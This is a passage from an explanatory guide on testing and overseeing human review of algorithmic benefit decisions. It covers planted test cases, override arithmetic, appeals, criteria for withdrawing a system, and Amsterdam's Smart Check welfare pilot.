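3. **Compare overrides with outcomes.** The office needs to know whether each override was right, and whether the recommendations that reviewers accepted were right too. Where no outcome will ever settle this, a second official can decide a sample of cases without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision.
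4. **Interview the reviewers.** People are poor judges of how far they rely on a system, as the European hiring and lending experiment showed. It is more useful to ask which decisions they wanted to change but did not, and why.
5. **Follow appeals.** Each successful appeal identifies a case that a reviewer got wrong, and the office can go back to see what that reviewer knew.

Reviewers should know that some cases are tests, but not which ones. The office should use the results to improve the oversight arrangement, not to punish individuals, because reviewers who fear punishment will put their effort into spotting test cases or override more recommendations to be safe. The office should repeat the test after a major update to the system or a large change of staff.

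### A worked example

Suppose the office checks 1,000 cases and establishes the right answer in each. The system made the wrong recommendation in 80 of them. Reviewers overrode 60 recommendations, but only 20 of those had been wrong.

| | Reviewer accepted | Reviewer overrode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 880 | 40 | 920 |
| System wrong | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

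The reviewers caught 20 of the 80 errors, or 25%, but they also turned 40 correct recommendations into wrong decisions. The office therefore made 100 mistakes, 60 that the reviewers missed and 40 that they introduced, compared with the 80 it would have made by following the system every time.

The office could not have learned this from its override rate of 6%, because that figure counts good and bad overrides alike. If all 60 overrides had been right, only 20 errors would have remained. If all 60 had been wrong, there would have been 140. For a yes-or-no decision, the number of errors after review is

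errors by the system + overrides − 2 × correct overrides,

so review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct.

The same problem affects real audits. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS thinks this raises questions about how independently the officers judged. The high rate is a good reason to investigate, but setting a target for overrides would be a mistake. If the benefits office persuaded its reviewers to override twice as often and they were right equally often, they would make 40 correct overrides and 80 wrong ones, raising total errors to 120.

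To estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch, the office needs enough errors for them to find. The usual formula for the number required is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²,

where p is the expected detection rate, d is the acceptable margin and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. With p = 0.25 and d = 0.10, n is 72.03, so the office needs 73 planted errors to estimate the rate within about ten percentage points. If it has no idea what rate to expect, it should use p = 0.5, which gives 97.

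Planting errors saves a lot of work, because the system is wrong in 8% of cases and the office would have to establish the right answer in about 913 ordinary cases to find 73 errors. The office should spread the planted errors over several weeks, since many strange recommendations at once would make reviewers more careful than usual. With ten reviewers, each would see only about seven planted errors, which is enough to judge the arrangement as a whole but far too few to rank individuals.

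The office must also measure how often reviewers reject sound advice. In the example, they did so in 40 of 920 cases, or about 4%. Although this is far below the 25% detection rate, reviewers rejected more sound recommendations than wrong ones, because sound ones were more than eleven times as common. Estimating the 4% rate to within two percentage points would take about 400 sound recommendations.

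### When the system is right

A reviewer could catch every error in such a test and still let people suffer ethical harms. An accuracy test would count the recommendation about the woman in hospital as correct, and might count an override as a mistake. The test therefore needs planted cases in which the output is correct but acting on it would be wrong. The benefits office could use these:

- A claimant missed two appointments because she was in hospital, which she explains in a letter on file.
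- A claimant missed a deadline after the office repeatedly wrote to him in a language it knew he could not read.
- The system correctly reports that a claimant is in debt, but the information comes from a confidential advice session.

A good reviewer would keep paying the first two claimants. In the third case, the reviewer should also report the problem to someone who can find out how the information reached the system. Each case needs a matching case with similar facts but no good reason to depart from the recommendation, such as a claimant who missed two appointments and ignored every attempt to contact him. Without the matching cases, a reviewer who kept paying everyone would get a perfect score.

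The right answer to a test case can be hard to determine. Langer and colleagues note that a system cannot satisfy all the definitions of fairness at once, and that many rules on oversight lack a known truth to test against. The office could ask a panel of officials, lawyers and people who have claimed benefits to judge the cases separately, and test only with those on which they agree. The contested cases would still be useful in training. Leaving them out makes the test easier than real work, but a team that fails the clear cases is unlikely to do better on the difficult ones.

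Planted cases cannot show that a system's aim is acceptable. The EDPS thinks organisations should reject some systems outright, such as those that read job applicants' emotions.

### Appeals and redress

Some wrong decisions will get past even good reviewers, and the affected person may be the only one who notices. A right of appeal alone is weak protection. Green objects that it makes people seek help after the decision has harmed them, and that many lack the knowledge or means to do so. Someone whose benefit stops today may also be unable to pay the rent before the appeal is heard.

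To challenge a decision, a person needs to know:

- that a system contributed to it, and what the system recommended;
- which facts the office relied on;
- the reason, in terms they can answer, such as "you missed appointments on 3 and 17 March" instead of "low engagement";
- who can change the decision, how to reach them and by when;
- whether payments will continue in the meantime.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) expects employers to tell job applicants about automated decisions when they first collect applicants' data, when they make such decisions and when an applicant asks for a copy of the data, according to Mondaq's *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations*. Rejected applicants most need this information so that they can appeal, because the ICO found that some hiring managers weighed up successful candidates' answers but rejected low scorers with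 a click, without considering their answers.

A low appeal rate doesn't show that decisions are good, although it is often taken as a sign that they are. Reviewers in the worked example made 100 wrong decisions, some of which favoured the claimant. If only three of the 1,000 people appealed, most of the wrong decisions against claimants would go unchallenged. People may not know that they can appeal, or may fear annoying an office they depend on. A high success rate among those who do appeal doesn't show the error rate among everyone else.

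To interpret a low appeal rate, the office can re-examine a random sample of unchallenged decisions and ask some of the people affected whether they knew how to appeal. If the decisions were sound and most people knew, the low rate is reassuring. If appeals triple after the office rewrites its letters, the old letters were probably deterring people from appealing.

Redress should extend beyond the person who complains. When one appeal shows that the system counts hospital stays as missed appointments, the office should search for everyone in the same position, restore their money and compensate them for losses such as late rent charges. The appeal body also needs the power to overturn a decision that was factually correct. If it may only check the records, someone who missed an appointment because she was in hospital will lose her appeal.

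### When to withdraw a system

Gaube and colleagues ask, as an open question, what should happen where meaningful oversight is not achievable. Green would improve or stop using an algorithm that nobody trusts without frequent overrides. An organisation should decide before launch what would count as failure, because by the time the results arrive it will have spent money and staked reputations on success. It should withdraw a system if any of the following is true.

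1. The aim or the use is wrong. No test result can change this.
2. Decisions made with the system are no better than decisions made without it, in accuracy or in the treatment people receive.
3. The system harms some groups more than an agreed limit allows, and an attempt to repair it has failed.
4. Reviewers miss too many serious errors or lack the time to consider cases, and the organisation cannot or will not change this.
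5. People cannot find out about decisions, challenge them and have them put right.

A fault that looks repairable may justify suspending the system instead of withdrawing it. The ICO suggests having a manual process ready and agreeing how long it can stand in while developers work on the system. If they miss the deadline, suspension should become withdrawal. A suspension can also be partial. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a hospital stops using a diagnostic tool only for the conditions it handles badly. Someone other than the project's manager should make the decision.

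### Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check shows how hard such a decision can be even when a city has prepared well. The model flagged welfare applications to investigate for possible mistakes or fraud. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city began designing it in 2019 and followed most of the usual advice on ethical AI. The city chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, left out gender, nationality and age, consulted outside experts and tested for bias. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, and the Dutch Algorithm Register records that an employee checked the applications it flagged.

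That check could not undo all the harm of a wrong flag, because the investigation itself was a burden. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of the investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and tested it on old applications, without affecting the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model and summary data, shows that whether the model was judged fair depended on the measure of fairness used.

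| Measure, first version of the model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, and the gap between nationalities almost disappeared. But the model became less fair to parents, according to Lighthouse Reports, and the gap in the share of wrong flags grew.

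In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. Smart Check was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that needed a closer look. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

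The comparison with caseworkers is uncertain because two accounts of the pilot conflict. The Pulitzer Center article states that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports, which worked on the same investigation, states in its account of the methods that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely, so the city could not compare the two during the pilot. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the model's results only with earlier figures for caseworkers.

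Smart Check still met two of the criteria for withdrawal, because it showed no improvement over the existing process and the repair for bias had failed. As Lighthouse Reports notes, the excess of flags might have been easy to fix by raising the score at which the model flagged someone. But this would not have explained why the bias had reversed. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. The city could have gone back to tests on old applications, which would have given him that time without exposing anyone to a wrongful investigation.

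It is harder to judge whether the aim was acceptable. In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates had asked the city to stop, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought it wrong to judge people by patterns in other people's past behaviour. He suggested looking instead for residents who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A successful pilot would not have answered these objections. The elected city council never voted on whether the aim was acceptable, because officials told its members about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

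Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, described stopping the pilot as "a decision to go back to the analog process." Stopping it put caseworkers back in charge, and the city's own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others. Berkers is right that the old process needed the same scrutiny, but its faults did not justify keeping a model that had done no better. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but, by June 2025, had postponed it several times.
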